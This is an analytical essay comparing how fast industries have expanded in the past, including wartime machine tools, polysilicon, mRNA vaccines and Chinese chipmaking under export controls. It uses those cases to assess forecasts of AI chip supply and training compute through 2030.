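Machine tool output peaked in 1942, but munitions output did not peak until late 1943 or early 1944. Tools last for years, so their makers sell the most while other factories are expanding. Suppose a country has 1,000 machines and replaces 5 percent of them each year, so it normally buys 50. To double its stock in two years, it has to buy about 550 a year. Once it stops expanding, it needs only 100 a year to maintain its stock, and orders fall by more than 80 percent. ASML risks a similar drop in orders if it expands to equip a wave of new fabs.

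### Who got the tools first

At first, toolmakers tried to supply car companies as well as arms factories. TIME reported that in early 1941 the government told them to stop delivering tools for civilian goods. The War Production Board's rules included "E" orders, which controlled the distribution of equipment, and "P" orders, which gave a manufacturer a preference rating for the parts and materials it needed (War Production Board, 1942).

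A buyer wrote its rating on the purchase order, and the supplier had to fill higher-rated orders first. *General Priorities Program*, part of the official history of the atomic bomb project, explains that the Board could raise the rating of an especially urgent order. If important orders still conflicted at one factory, the Board told the factory which to make first. Ranking orders sent tools where a shortage would most harm the war effort, but it didn't increase the number of tools produced.

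The system worked less well in the Korean War. *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Small Business, describes small manufacturers who needed machine tools to bid for defence contracts but couldn't get the tools without already having a contract. A Houston company with a priority rating ordered a lathe in September 1950 for delivery the following May. The toolmaker postponed delivery five times, finally promising it for June 1952.

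A country that has expanded an industry quickly once can't count on doing it again. The committee had expected toolmakers to repeat their wartime expansion, when output rose to over ten times its prewar average within three years. But the industry had shrunk badly after 1945, and the government didn't provide substantial help until more than a year after the Korean War began.

EUV machine production is harder to expand than machine tool production was. About 300 companies made machine tools in 1952, and makers of other machinery could help them in wartime. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and its plans for 2027 imply growth of about 1.3-fold, compared with 1.9-fold a year for machine tools.

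### The learning curve

Factories also produced more because each plane or ship needed less work than the one before. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright described this as a learning curve: the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. As a formula,

*c = c₁ × Z^(−b)*

where *c₁* is the cost of the first unit, *Z* is the number made so far and *b* determines how fast the cost falls. When *b* is 0.32, each doubling lowers the cost by 20 percent.

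Suppose the hundredth plane takes 50,000 hours of work, each doubling cuts that by 20 percent, and the factory's workers provide 10 million hours a month:

| Planes built so far | Hours for the next plane | Planes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50,000 | 200 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 250 |
| 400 | 32,000 | 313 |
| 800 | 25,600 | 391 |
| 1,600 | 20,480 | 488 |

Monthly output more than doubles without extra workers, but the gains slow over time. The factory goes from its 100th plane to its 200th in about two weeks, but takes nearly two months to go from its 800th to its 1,600th.

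The curve doesn't prove that experience causes the savings, because costs can also fall over time with better materials or ideas from other industries. When output grows steadily, experience and time rise together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically.

Wartime orders make this easier because they rose and then fell. Ford's output of one armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the next spring, yet the hours needed per car kept falling. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) use data on hundreds of military products to estimate

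*c = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)*

where *t* is time and *a* is the rate at which costs fall regardless of experience. They conclude that experience and time each account for about half of the decline in costs, although the results vary widely between products. Making units faster would therefore bring forward only about half of the savings.

Liberty ship construction was long a standard example of learning from experience. Peter Thompson re-examined it in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), using wartime records of the yards' equipment and the ships' quality. According to Lafond and colleagues, he showed that added capital explains most of the rise in output per worker. Thompson also found that the yards achieved some of their gains by building worse ships. A forecast based on the original learning curve would therefore overstate the gains from experience alone.

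Fabs also improve with experience, mainly by raising yield, but much of this gain may not carry over to the next product. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of DRAM in which experience with one generation helped with the next in only two of seven cases.

### Did mobilization harm productivity?

In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field argues that the war lowered productivity in American manufacturing, mainly because companies suddenly had to make unfamiliar products. Most of what they learned applied only to those products, many of which they stopped making when the war ended. The rubber shortage also reduced productivity. To save tyres, the government rationed petrol and imposed a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, which made it harder for people to get to work.

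Ristuccia and Tooze reach a more favourable conclusion about metalworking, where output per worker was 64 percent higher in 1944 than in 1929. They attribute the disagreement partly to Field's broader measure, but mainly to his comparison of 1941 with 1948, which leaves out the peak of the war effort. But Field also finds a decline between 1941 and 1945, so the choice of years can't explain all of the difference.

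Neither view contradicts the growth rates in the table. A country can greatly increase output while becoming less efficient if it adds enough workers and machines. Chipmakers are less able to do this because both are scarce. But a company that copies an existing N3 fab avoids the main problem Field describes, because its engineers already know how to make the product.

### Wartime advantages and their equivalents in chipmaking

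**Converted plants** gave the war effort a large stock of buildings and machines. In spring 1942, the magazine Steel (1942) reported that government orders would end almost all production of consumer durables within three months. Conversion was practical because many American factories used flexible machines. Ristuccia and Tooze cite an estimate that pure mass production accounted for only 12 percent of the value added by metalworking companies in 1923.

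Fabs are flexible in a similar way, since the same N3 line can make phone processors or AI chips. But AI companies already use more than half of N3 output, the supply of older lines to convert is limited, and factories outside the chip industry lack suitable cleanrooms.

Idle labour was plentiful in 1940, when about one American worker in seven was unemployed. Machines were idle too, because many factories ran only one or two shifts. By 1944, labour was the tightest resource, according to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945), which describes many separate shortages of particular skills in particular places. Chipmaking today is closer to 1944 than to 1940, because fabs already run day and night and the industry has no large reserve of unemployed process engineers or mirror makers.

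**Frozen designs** let factories repeat the same work. In 1942, the government's Rubber Survey Committee recommended no more substitutions in the plans for synthetic rubber. Shipyards sometimes sent finished Liberty ships straight to a repair yard for changes rather than delay the production line.

Chipmakers can copy a proven process from one fab to another, but freezing chip designs would be a much greater sacrifice. A designer that kept making the same chip to simplify production would give up most of the recent growth in computing power per chip.

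**State finance** removed much of the risk that now makes chipmakers cautious. The government owned the rubber plants, and on new weapons with unknown costs it often paid the manufacturer's expenses plus a fixed fee. By March 1942, speed of delivery was the first criterion for awarding contracts, and price was no longer among the criteria. The public also bore the losses after the war. The Senate committee heard that one college had paid $4,480 for 62 surplus machine tools that had cost the government $204,417, and had resold 45 of them for more than $120,000.

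Subsidies to chipmakers cover only part of the cost of a fab, and governments haven't promised to buy the output. An AI company that paid for a fab itself would give the chipmaker security similar to what governments gave manufacturers during the war.

**Accepting defects** saved time. The government expected Liberty ships to last only five years, and some developed serious cracks. Synthetic rubber tyres heated up more than natural rubber ones. Chip designers already accept some defects by switching off the faulty part of a processor and selling the rest. If 70 percent of dies now work, finding a use for every faulty one would raise output by at most 43 percent. That one-time gain would equal about five months of growth at the recent rate.

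## How fast have newer industries expanded?

When solar panel makers ran short of purified silicon in the mid-2000s, world output grew only about 1.2-fold a year until 2008, then about 1.5-fold a year until 2012 as new plants opened, and the price collapsed. Vaccine makers expanded much faster in 2021, mainly by using existing factories, while governments carried much of the financial risk. China's advanced chipmakers also have strong government support, but export controls keep them from buying the best machines.

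### Silicon for solar panels

Polysilicon is extremely pure silicon, the raw material for both chip wafers and most solar cells. Until the early 2000s, the chip industry used most of it, a fairly steady 20,000 to 25,000 tonnes a year, according to pv magazine's *What's next for polysilicon?* (2021). The small solar industry had long relied on the chip industry's scrap.

In January 2004 Germany raised the guaranteed price for solar electricity. New solar installations worldwide grew by 90 percent that year, and demand for chip wafers rose by 23 percent. Polysilicon makers held back from expanding because they had invested heavily in the 1990s and chip sales had then slumped in 1998. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Market Analysis* explains that they wanted solar companies to sign long-term contracts and pay in advance. Solar companies saw little reason to do so while silicon was cheap on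 the spot market, where buyers pay for immediate delivery. Wacker, a large German maker, announced its first such contracts in April 2005, when the spot price was almost three times its 2003 level.

Expanding an existing plant took another 18 to 24 months, and building a new one could take three years, including the ramp-up. The prices and installation figures below come from Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Price Trend* (2025). The output figures for 2005 and 2006 come from Föll's *Commercial Poly-Silicon Specifications*, and the 2008 figure comes from PV Tech's *Polysilicon shipments fueled by solar industry demand in 2008*. The last two output figures come from Bernreuter Research's *The 2014 Who's Who of Solar Silicon Production*.

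| Year | Average spot price per kilogram | World output, tonnes | Growth in new solar installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $28 | — | — |
| 2004 | $45 | — | 90% |
| 2005 | $115 | 26,000 | 35% |
| 2006 | $250 | 29,000 (forecast) | 19% |
| 2007 | $330 | — | 62% |
| 2008 | $360 | 44,000 | 116% |
| 2009 | $80 | — | 25% |
| 2010 | $60 | 140,000 (solar grade only) | 158% |
| 2011 | $56 | — | — |
| 2012 | $22 | 238,000 | — |
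| 2013 | $17 | 228,000 | — |

The spot price peaked at $475 in March 2008, 17 times the 2003 average. Buyers with contracts paid less, but contract prices also rose fivefold between 2004 and 2008.

Despite the shortage, yearly solar installations quadrupled between 2005 and 2008, while polysilicon output rose by only about 70 percent. Solar companies got most of the extra silicon. If chipmakers' use grew in line with their wafer production, about 21,000 tonnes were left for solar in 2008, roughly 2.4 times as much as in 2005. The rest of the growth came from using less silicon per panel and finding substitutes. Manufacturers sliced thinner wafers, which helped cut the silicon in each watt of solar cells from 13 grams to 10 during 2005. In 2007 they bought 60 percent more scrap from chipmakers, and production of thin-film panels, which need no polysilicon, more than doubled.

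High prices also drew in dozens of new companies. The number of polysilicon plants rose from 11 in 2004 to 61 in 2010. *Déjà vu on the polysilicon market* (Bernreuter, 2024) reports that China had two makers in 2005 and 41 in 2010. Much of the new capacity arrived as demand weakened. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and a new cap on Spain's solar subsidies was about to remove 2 gigawatts of yearly demand. The spot price fell from about $375 in August to $165 in December. It stayed above $50 until late 2011, when more large plants opened, and then fell below $20. More than 40 plants closed between late 2010 and early 2013, and the industry lost about 135,000 tonnes of capacity, equal to more than half of its 2012 output.

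Long-term contracts gave polysilicon makers less protection than they had hoped. After the spot price fell below the contract price in 2011, even the largest makers had to renegotiate with their customers. Memory makers, who have committed up to 70 percent of their capacity under long-term agreements, could face the same problem if demand for AI falls.

Bernreuter Research calls this alternation of shortage and glut a pork cycle, after a similar pattern in pig farming. Companies start building plants when prices are high, and the plants open years later, all at about the same time. By then it is too expensive to stop the ones still under construction.

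The cycle repeated on a larger scale in the 2020s, this time almost entirely in China. The spot price of polysilicon rose from less than $7 in June 2020 to $39 in 2022. Local governments competed for factories by offering free land, lower taxes and cheap electricity, and Bernreuter Research counted 38 companies planning to enter the business. By the end of 2024, China could make about 3.25 million tonnes a year and produced 93.5 percent of the world's supply, according to Bernreuter's *Polysilicon Industry Is Risking New Shortage*. Unsold stocks had reached 400,000 tonnes.

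Chinese output then fell by 29.6 percent in the first ten months of 2025, to 1.11 million tonnes (Xiao, 2025, *Chinese polysilicon production has recorded its first decline in 12 years*). That December the spot price was back below $7. The figures imply that world output in 2024 was about 2 million tonnes, nine times as much as in 2013. Even with China's subsidies and fast builders, output grew only about 1.2-fold a year over those 11 years. A new plant in China can still take two years, according to Bernreuter Research's *Why the pork cycle has returned to the polysilicon market*.

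Many companies were able to enter because the main production process dates from the 1950s. Leading-edge chipmaking is harder to enter, so a shortage of N3 wafers will attract fewer new suppliers, and TSMC has less reason to fear dozens of rivals opening plants at once. Memory makers are more exposed to a glut because the three major producers are all expanding at the same time and CXMT is growing too.

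### mRNA vaccines

An mRNA vaccine contains genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus. To produce it, a company makes the messenger RNA, encloses it in tiny fat particles called lipid nanoparticles, and fills vials with the mixture. Regulators authorized the first two mRNA vaccines, from Pfizer and BioNTech and from Moderna, in December 2020, less than a year after China shared the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus.

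Output then grew quickly. Moderna sold 102 million doses in the first quarter of 2021, 199 million in the second, 208 million in the third and 297 million in the fourth, according to its quarterly results. Pfizer and BioNTech, which had more factories at the start, made about 3 billion doses that year.

Companies could deliver so early because they had set up mass production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Bown and Bollyky (2021), in *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic*, list the contracts that paid for this. The American government signed six contracts worth $1 billion or more before the first results from the final stage of trials arrived in November 2020:

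| Date in 2020 | Company | Amount | American authorization by July 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Novavax | $1.6 billion | No |
| 21 July | Pfizer | $1.95 billion | Yes |
| 30 July | Sanofi and GSK | $2.04 billion | No |
| 5 August | Johnson & Johnson | $1 billion | Yes |
| 11 August | Moderna | $1.53 billion | Yes |
| 28 October | AstraZeneca | $1.6 billion | No |

More than half of this money went to vaccines that American regulators had not authorized by July 2021. Any company would have found it hard to justify those losses to its shareholders, but for a government they were small compared with the cost of the pandemic.

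Britain similarly committed £2.9 billion for 267 million doses and paid £914 million of it up front. The European Union didn't sign with Pfizer or Moderna until November. Bown and Bollyky think the delay may have made companies less willing to build up European production early.

American government money probably helped Moderna start large-scale production sooner. The company had no large plant, so in May 2020 it hired Lonza, a Swiss contract manufacturer. Lonza's production line in New Hampshire, which the American government helped pay for, began large-scale production that year. Its three lines in Switzerland, which apparently had no such support, had not started by early January 2021. The Swiss lines were designed to make three times as many doses, so the subsidy may not account for the whole difference.

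Money did much less to speed up construction. In May 2021 BioNTech announced a new government-subsidized plant in Singapore, which it didn't expect to operate until 2023. An existing plant that it bought from Novartis in Germany was working by February 2021, but few such plants were available. BioNTech's chief executive, Uğur Şahin, said there weren't "unused, specialized factories sitting around the world".

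Shortages of lipids, filters and the disposable plastic bags that line production tanks also held back vaccine production. The US government had paid for more vials and syringes in June and July 2020, well before anyone needed them. It didn't fund more bags until October, or more filters until April 2021, after vaccine makers had complained.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the government put its orders ahead of a supplier's other orders, much like the wartime priority ratings. Pfizer's July 2020 contract had no priority rating under the act, and by December the company was struggling to get about nine specialized products. It recycled filters to make them last. Pfizer received a rating with its second contract, on 22 December. Ratings could only redirect existing supplies, however, so Catalent, a contract manufacturer, had to stop bottling a drug for thyroid eye disease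 to make room for vaccines.

COVID vaccine supply grew when more companies learned to make the scarce inputs. For example, Pfizer and BioNTech went from two lipid producers to eight, according to CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine supply chains evolved over time*.

Speed also led to expensive mistakes. Emergent BioSolutions, which had a $628 million government contract, made two different vaccines at one plant. Cross-contamination ruined up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and more were lost later. The plant was not allowed to resume making the vaccine until the end of July 2021.

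Chipmakers wait to see whether AI demand will last before they expand, much as vaccine makers normally wait for trial results. A government or an AI company could end that wait by paying for fabs that might stand idle. But the fabs would still take two to three years to build, a delay vaccine makers mostly avoided by using existing buildings.

### China's chipmakers under export controls

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines used to make advanced logic and memory chips. Japan and the Netherlands later added their own limits on equipment. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, and the controls also cover ASML's better DUV machines. In December 2024, the United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its restrictions.

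These rules affect older chips much less. In *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, Hsiao (2026) reports that Chinese fabs were able to fill their older production lines, raise prices and make money in the first half of 2026, mostly from Chinese customers. Hsiao also finds that China still lags in lithography, the best measuring equipment and leading-edge chips.

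SMIC, China's largest foundry, had its first $3 billion quarter in the spring of 2026 and used 93.7 percent of its capacity (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Revenue rose to $3.19 billion in the third quarter, 90.8 percent of it from China (Ma 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*). These figures don't measure AI processor production, and the AI-related products that SMIC singled out were power, memory and controller chips.

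SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, packs transistors about as densely as N6, an improved 7-nanometre process that TSMC introduced in 2020. SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 and compared it with a chip made with N6. SMIC needs many more DUV exposures than TSMC to print the same features, and its process is less mature and more expensive. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) also reports that the processor is much less energy-efficient than foreign rivals.

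Estimates of how many such wafers China can make differ widely:

| Source | Advanced wafers per month | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, SMIC only | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | 1.3× |
| Nikkei, cited by TrendForce, all of China | Under 20,000 in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years | At least 2.2× (target) |

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* may forecast what SMIC's machines could process, while Nikkei's sources may be counting what Chinese fabs actually produce. The lower number fits better with the shortage that Liang and Li (2026) describe in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, but demand could also be high enough to use up 60,000 wafers a month.

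Even 60,000 wafers would be less than a fifth of what TSMC shipped from its 3- and 5-nanometre families at the end of 2025, and each would provide less computing power than a TSMC wafer. A second Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, will add only a few thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

Some of Nikkei's sources also mentioned a goal of 500,000 more wafers by 2030. That increase alone would exceed the combined output of TSMC's two families. TrendForce doubts that China can expand that much while export controls limit its access to equipment.

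SMIC doesn't publish its yields, which matter as much as the number of wafers. Each extra exposure is another chance to misalign a layer. If a process has 30 extra steps and each ruins 0.5 percent of the dies, together they ruin 14 percent. SemiAnalysis expects Huawei's Ascend AI processors to need at most 20,000 wafers a month. With 60 large dies per wafer, that would give Huawei 5.8 million working dies a year at a yield of 40 percent, or 10.1 million at 70 percent. Raising the yield from 40 to 70 percent would add as many working dies as processing 15,000 more wafers a month at 40 percent.

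AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies can't freely import. China's main hope for making its own is the memory maker CXMT. Judging by its growing share of a DRAM market that grew by 59.5 percent, CXMT's revenue roughly doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026. Most of the increase came from higher prices. If CXMT's prices rose about 60 percent, like the contract prices of ordinary DRAM, it shipped about 25 percent more memory.

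*China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that CXMT started mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM in September. The first products are memory chips for phones and other mobile devices, not HBM. The article also reports that Huawei brought its next Ascend chip forward by nine months, to early 2027. Even with a finished design, Huawei will still have to compete for SMIC's wafers.

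China is also trying to build the EUV machines it lacks. If its engineers take as long as ASML did to get from working EUV machines to mass production, the few machines Patel expects by 2030 won't matter much until the mid-2030s. The engineers may be quicker because they know the technology works and can study ASML's published research, but they also have to develop suppliers of mirrors and light sources.

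China's polysilicon makers had political support similar to that of its chipmakers, but they could also get all the equipment they needed, and they came to dominate the world market. Government money has kept SMIC growing and led to a process comparable to N6 without EUV machines, but it hasn't made up for the productivity SMIC loses by not having them.

### Growth rates compared

| Case | Growth per year | Lead time | Scarcest input | What followed |
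|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon, 2005–08 | 1.2× | 1.5–3 years | Finished plants | Record prices |
| Polysilicon, 2008–12 | 1.5× | 1.5–3 years | None after 2008 | Price collapse and over 40 closures |
| mRNA vaccines, 2021 (Moderna's sales) | 4.2× | About 7 months in existing buildings, 2 years for a new plant | Suitable plants, lipids, filters and bags | Surplus in 2022 |
| China's advanced logic, 2025–27 (SemiAnalysis forecast) | 1.3× | 1–2 years (government target) | Lithography and other advanced machines | Designers competing for wafers |

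The vaccine rate is annualized from three quarters of growth. Moderna could not have sustained it for long, because it started from almost nothing and used up the available contract manufacturers. The polysilicon rates are a better guide to an industry that has to build large, specialized plants. TSMC's N3 capacity would grow about as fast as polysilicon did during the shortage if its four new N3 fabs each add 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2029.

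Epoch AI has compared the growth of AI with other fast expansions. The computing power used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year, faster than the peak rates for three earlier technologies:

| Technology | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone adoption | 1980–87 | 2× |
| Solar capacity installation | 2001–10 | 1.5× |
| Human genome sequencing | 2008–15 | 3.3× |

These rates don't show how fast factories can expand, because adoption can grow even if factory output doesn't. If people own 100 phones and a factory makes a steady 100 a year, the number of phones in use doubles in the first year, grows by half in the second and by a third in the third. Early mobile phones also used only a tiny part of the electronics industry's output, so their makers could double production without waiting for new chip factories.

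Solar capacity can likewise grow faster than the supply of silicon, because manufacturers keep getting more power from each gram. By 2023 a gigawatt of new panels needed a quarter as much polysilicon as in 2006. Genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year largely because each new machine could read far more DNA than older ones. Similarly, more of the 2.5-fold yearly growth in AI computing power has come from more powerful chips than from a larger number of them.

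## What do forecasts of computing power to 2030 assume about chip supply?

Most published forecasts predict that chipmakers will supply enough accelerators for the largest AI models to keep growing at roughly their recent pace until 2030. They assume investors will keep paying for more chips. Several also assume that the leading AI company can take a larger share of the world's supply, but its share can't keep growing for long.

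### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In August 2024, Epoch AI asked whether the computation used to train the largest AI models could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. On that trend, the largest training run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took. Epoch AI expected electricity to be the tightest limit, followed by chips.

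Epoch AI estimated that packaging and memory would limit how fast AI chip production could grow. TSMC planned to expand its CoWoS packaging capacity by 60 percent a year, and SK hynix expected demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to grow at the same rate. Epoch AI therefore assumed that output of AI chips would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year.

Epoch AI expected wafers to be less of a problem. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital spending grew 15 percent a year and its wafer capacity grew 8 percent. At the same ratio, if spending grew 50 percent a year, capacity would grow 27 percent. Epoch AI assumed more cautious capacity growth of 5 to 20 percent a year, with about a fifth of leading-edge wafers going to AI chips.

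It then estimated how many chips one company could use for a single run. The company would own 10 to 40 percent of the world's AI chips, use about 80 percent of them for training and train for two to nine months. The middle estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The size of the run follows from

*operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds*

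Epoch AI's middle estimate of the largest training run that chip supply would allow was 9 × 10²⁹ operations. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so 100 million H100s running at 40 percent of that speed would need a little over four months to complete such a run.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations needs only about 20 million chips. If one company can get a fifth of all chips, the world needs about 100 million for that company to do the run. But for one company to use 100 million chips for training, the world would need about 625 million (100 million ÷ 0.2 ÷ 0.8).

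In Epoch AI's forecast, electricity limited the size of a training run more than chip supply did. Epoch AI expected the power capacity of American data centres to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with 60 used for computing other than AI. The remaining 30 gigawatts would be ten times what AI had in late 2023. One company might have a third of this and use 80 percent of its share, about 8 gigawatts, for a single run.

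Epoch AI estimated the power a training run would need by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would take 5,000 times as much computation. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by two and longer training by three, so the run would need about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI concluded that such a run would probably be possible, although its estimate of the available power ranged from 2 to 45 gigawatts.

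### How the 2024 assumptions have held up

| | Epoch AI's assumption | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity | +30–100% a year | +87% in 2025 |
| Leading-edge wafers | +5–20% a year | Over +30% a year to late 2025 |
| AI's share of these wafers | About 20% | 12% in 2025, roughly 30% in 2026 |
| TSMC's capital spending | +15% a year in the past, +50% in the fast case | +44% a year from 2024 to 2026 |
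| AI chip output, by silicon area | +30–100% a year | Roughly +85% a year |
| American AI data centres | 30 GW in 2030 | Roughly 17–22 GW at the end of 2025 |

Some of these figures are rough. The wafer figure comes from two Epoch AI estimates made with different methods, so part of the growth may come only from the change in method. The figure for silicon area is the 2.5-fold growth in computing power divided by 1.35, the usual yearly gain in computing power per unit of area. The last figure is the 30 gigawatts that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need, multiplied by 72 percent, Epoch AI's estimate of the American share of AI computing power. Its lower end allows three months for installation.

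The sources for Epoch AI's 2024 forecast expected output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to grow by 45 to 60 percent a year. The largest chip designers' spending on HBM nearly tripled in 2025. But memory makers allocated only about a quarter more wafers to HBM in 2026, so output probably grew more slowly that year than the forecast assumed.

The power forecast was much too low. American AI data centres probably passed 30 gigawatts in 2026, four years earlier than forecast. Epoch AI also expected single campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. By mid-2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, already had about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would pass 5 gigawatts in 2028.

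Epoch AI was right that packaging and memory would be the bottlenecks in 2025, but it did not expect wafers to run short so soon. It thought AI might come to dominate TSMC's leading-edge production, as Apple did in 2023, when it took about 90 percent of 3-nanometre output, but left this out of its main forecast.

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would use no more than about 40 percent of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre capacity by 2027. He concluded that a wafer shortage before then was very unlikely. The percentage may turn out to be about right, but combining the two process families was a mistake, because the 3-nanometre family (N3) ran short on its own in 2026.

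Dean's forecast of total computing power was close for 2025 but looks too low for 2026. He expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and chip designers had sold about 20 million by then. He expected 40 million at the end of 2026, but the total will be about 53 million if sales grow 2.5-fold that year. Dean also forecast $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026, while capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year.

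Training runs are harder to check because AI companies rarely publish the size of their runs. The largest known run trained xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, the largest runs would have to grow threefold a year from there, compared with about fivefold a year since 2020.

### When one company grows faster than the world

In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues conclude that chip constraints are significant but unlikely to slow the growth of the largest models before 2030, "if investment is sustained". They expect that training runs 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's could be possible by then, whereas continuing the current trend would require runs only 10,000 times the size. Their main reason is that a large AI company can buy a bigger share of the world's chips even if total output grows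 slowly.

Bengio and colleagues cite Epoch AI's 2024 study for what chip production allows, and their estimate that one company might own 10 to 40 percent of the chips matches Epoch AI's, so they don't provide independent support for its forecast. They also include four scenarios from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, which considers all four plausible. In one, hardware shortages and disappointed investors slow the growth of computing power.

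The argument about shares rests on simple multiplication:

*growth of one company's computing power = growth of the world total × growth of its share*

Dean, for example, expected the world's total computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5-fold a year. The leading company's computing power would therefore grow about 3.4-fold a year.

At the end of 2025, AI companies had plenty of room to increase their share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the chips in operation, and OpenAI and Anthropic together 15 to 20 percent. Other companies used many of the rest for jobs such as choosing what appears in social media feeds or running smaller models.

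OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. The table shows what happens if OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent and both keep up that pace:

| End of year | Their share if the world total grows 3× a year | 2.5× a year | 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% | 32% | 40% |
| 2027 | 36% | 51% | 80% |
| 2028 | 47% | 82% | Impossible |
| 2029 | 63% | Impossible | |
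| 2030 | 84% | | |

The world total tripled in 2025, but sales of new chips have been growing only 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too, and in 2029 the two companies would no longer be able to grow faster than the total. Their growth could slow earlier, because Google, Meta and others also want more chips.

The leading AI companies' use of computing power has not slowed much so far. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as total supply. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion by 2030, about 8 percent of current world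 output.

The same problem affects Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 forecast commissioned by Google DeepMind. It projects that the computing power used in a training run will grow four to five times a year, but that installed computing power will grow only 2.3 times a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for Nvidia's chips since 2019. Epoch AI argues that there is room for training to grow faster than supply because one run uses only about 2.5 percent of installed capacity. After five years, however, one run would use about 40 percent if training grew four times a year and more than 100 percent if it grew five times. Longer runs would reduce the number of chips needed, but Epoch AI expects the length of runs to level off, and faster growth in chip supply would help more.

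### Does growth slow after 2028?

In *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nesov (2025) argues that spending on the largest training systems will soon stop rising unless AI becomes an enormous commercial success. He compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one planned for OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026, which would have about 160 times the computing power. That is growth of 3.55-fold a year. Most of it comes from spending, which he estimates grows 2.35-fold a year, and the rest comes from cheaper computation.

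At that pace, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 cost barely plausible and the 2030 cost unaffordable without a commercial breakthrough. If spending stopped growing, computing power would increase only as fast as computing power per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would become 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

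A commenter replied with a calculation based on chip supply, using growth rates close to Dean's. It multiplies yearly growth of 1.35-fold in computing power per unit of chip area, 1.65-fold in AI chip production and 1.5-fold in the leading company's share, which gives about 3.3-fold a year. The commenter expected that once reallocation ends and the company's share stops rising, production would grow 1.3-fold a year and computing power per unit of area 1.2-fold, which gives 1.56-fold. Nesov's approach gives almost the same result if spending still grows 10 percent a year (1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54).

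The two sides disagreed about what limits a single company. Nesov's side treats the company's budget as decisive and its share of the world's chips as almost irrelevant. That was reasonable when the largest companies used a small part of the supply, but it becomes less reasonable as their share approaches half. Lower chip prices would not change Nesov's conclusion much. He estimates that eliminating chip designers' profit entirely would save less than three of the 22 years.

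Events since the post make an early financial limit less likely. One reply suggested that, without much better AI, a winning company might bring in around $100 billion a year, like today's technology giants. Anthropic had reached almost half that by May 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity to produce it was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figures are weak evidence for spending because they mix cheap models with expensive ones, but they show no sign that buyers are about to lose interest.

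A shortage of fab capacity is therefore the more likely cause of a slowdown around 2028. Another commenter expected fab capacity to become a problem around then, and N3 wafers ran short earlier. Epoch AI's argument that larger expansions have longer lead times also supports this.

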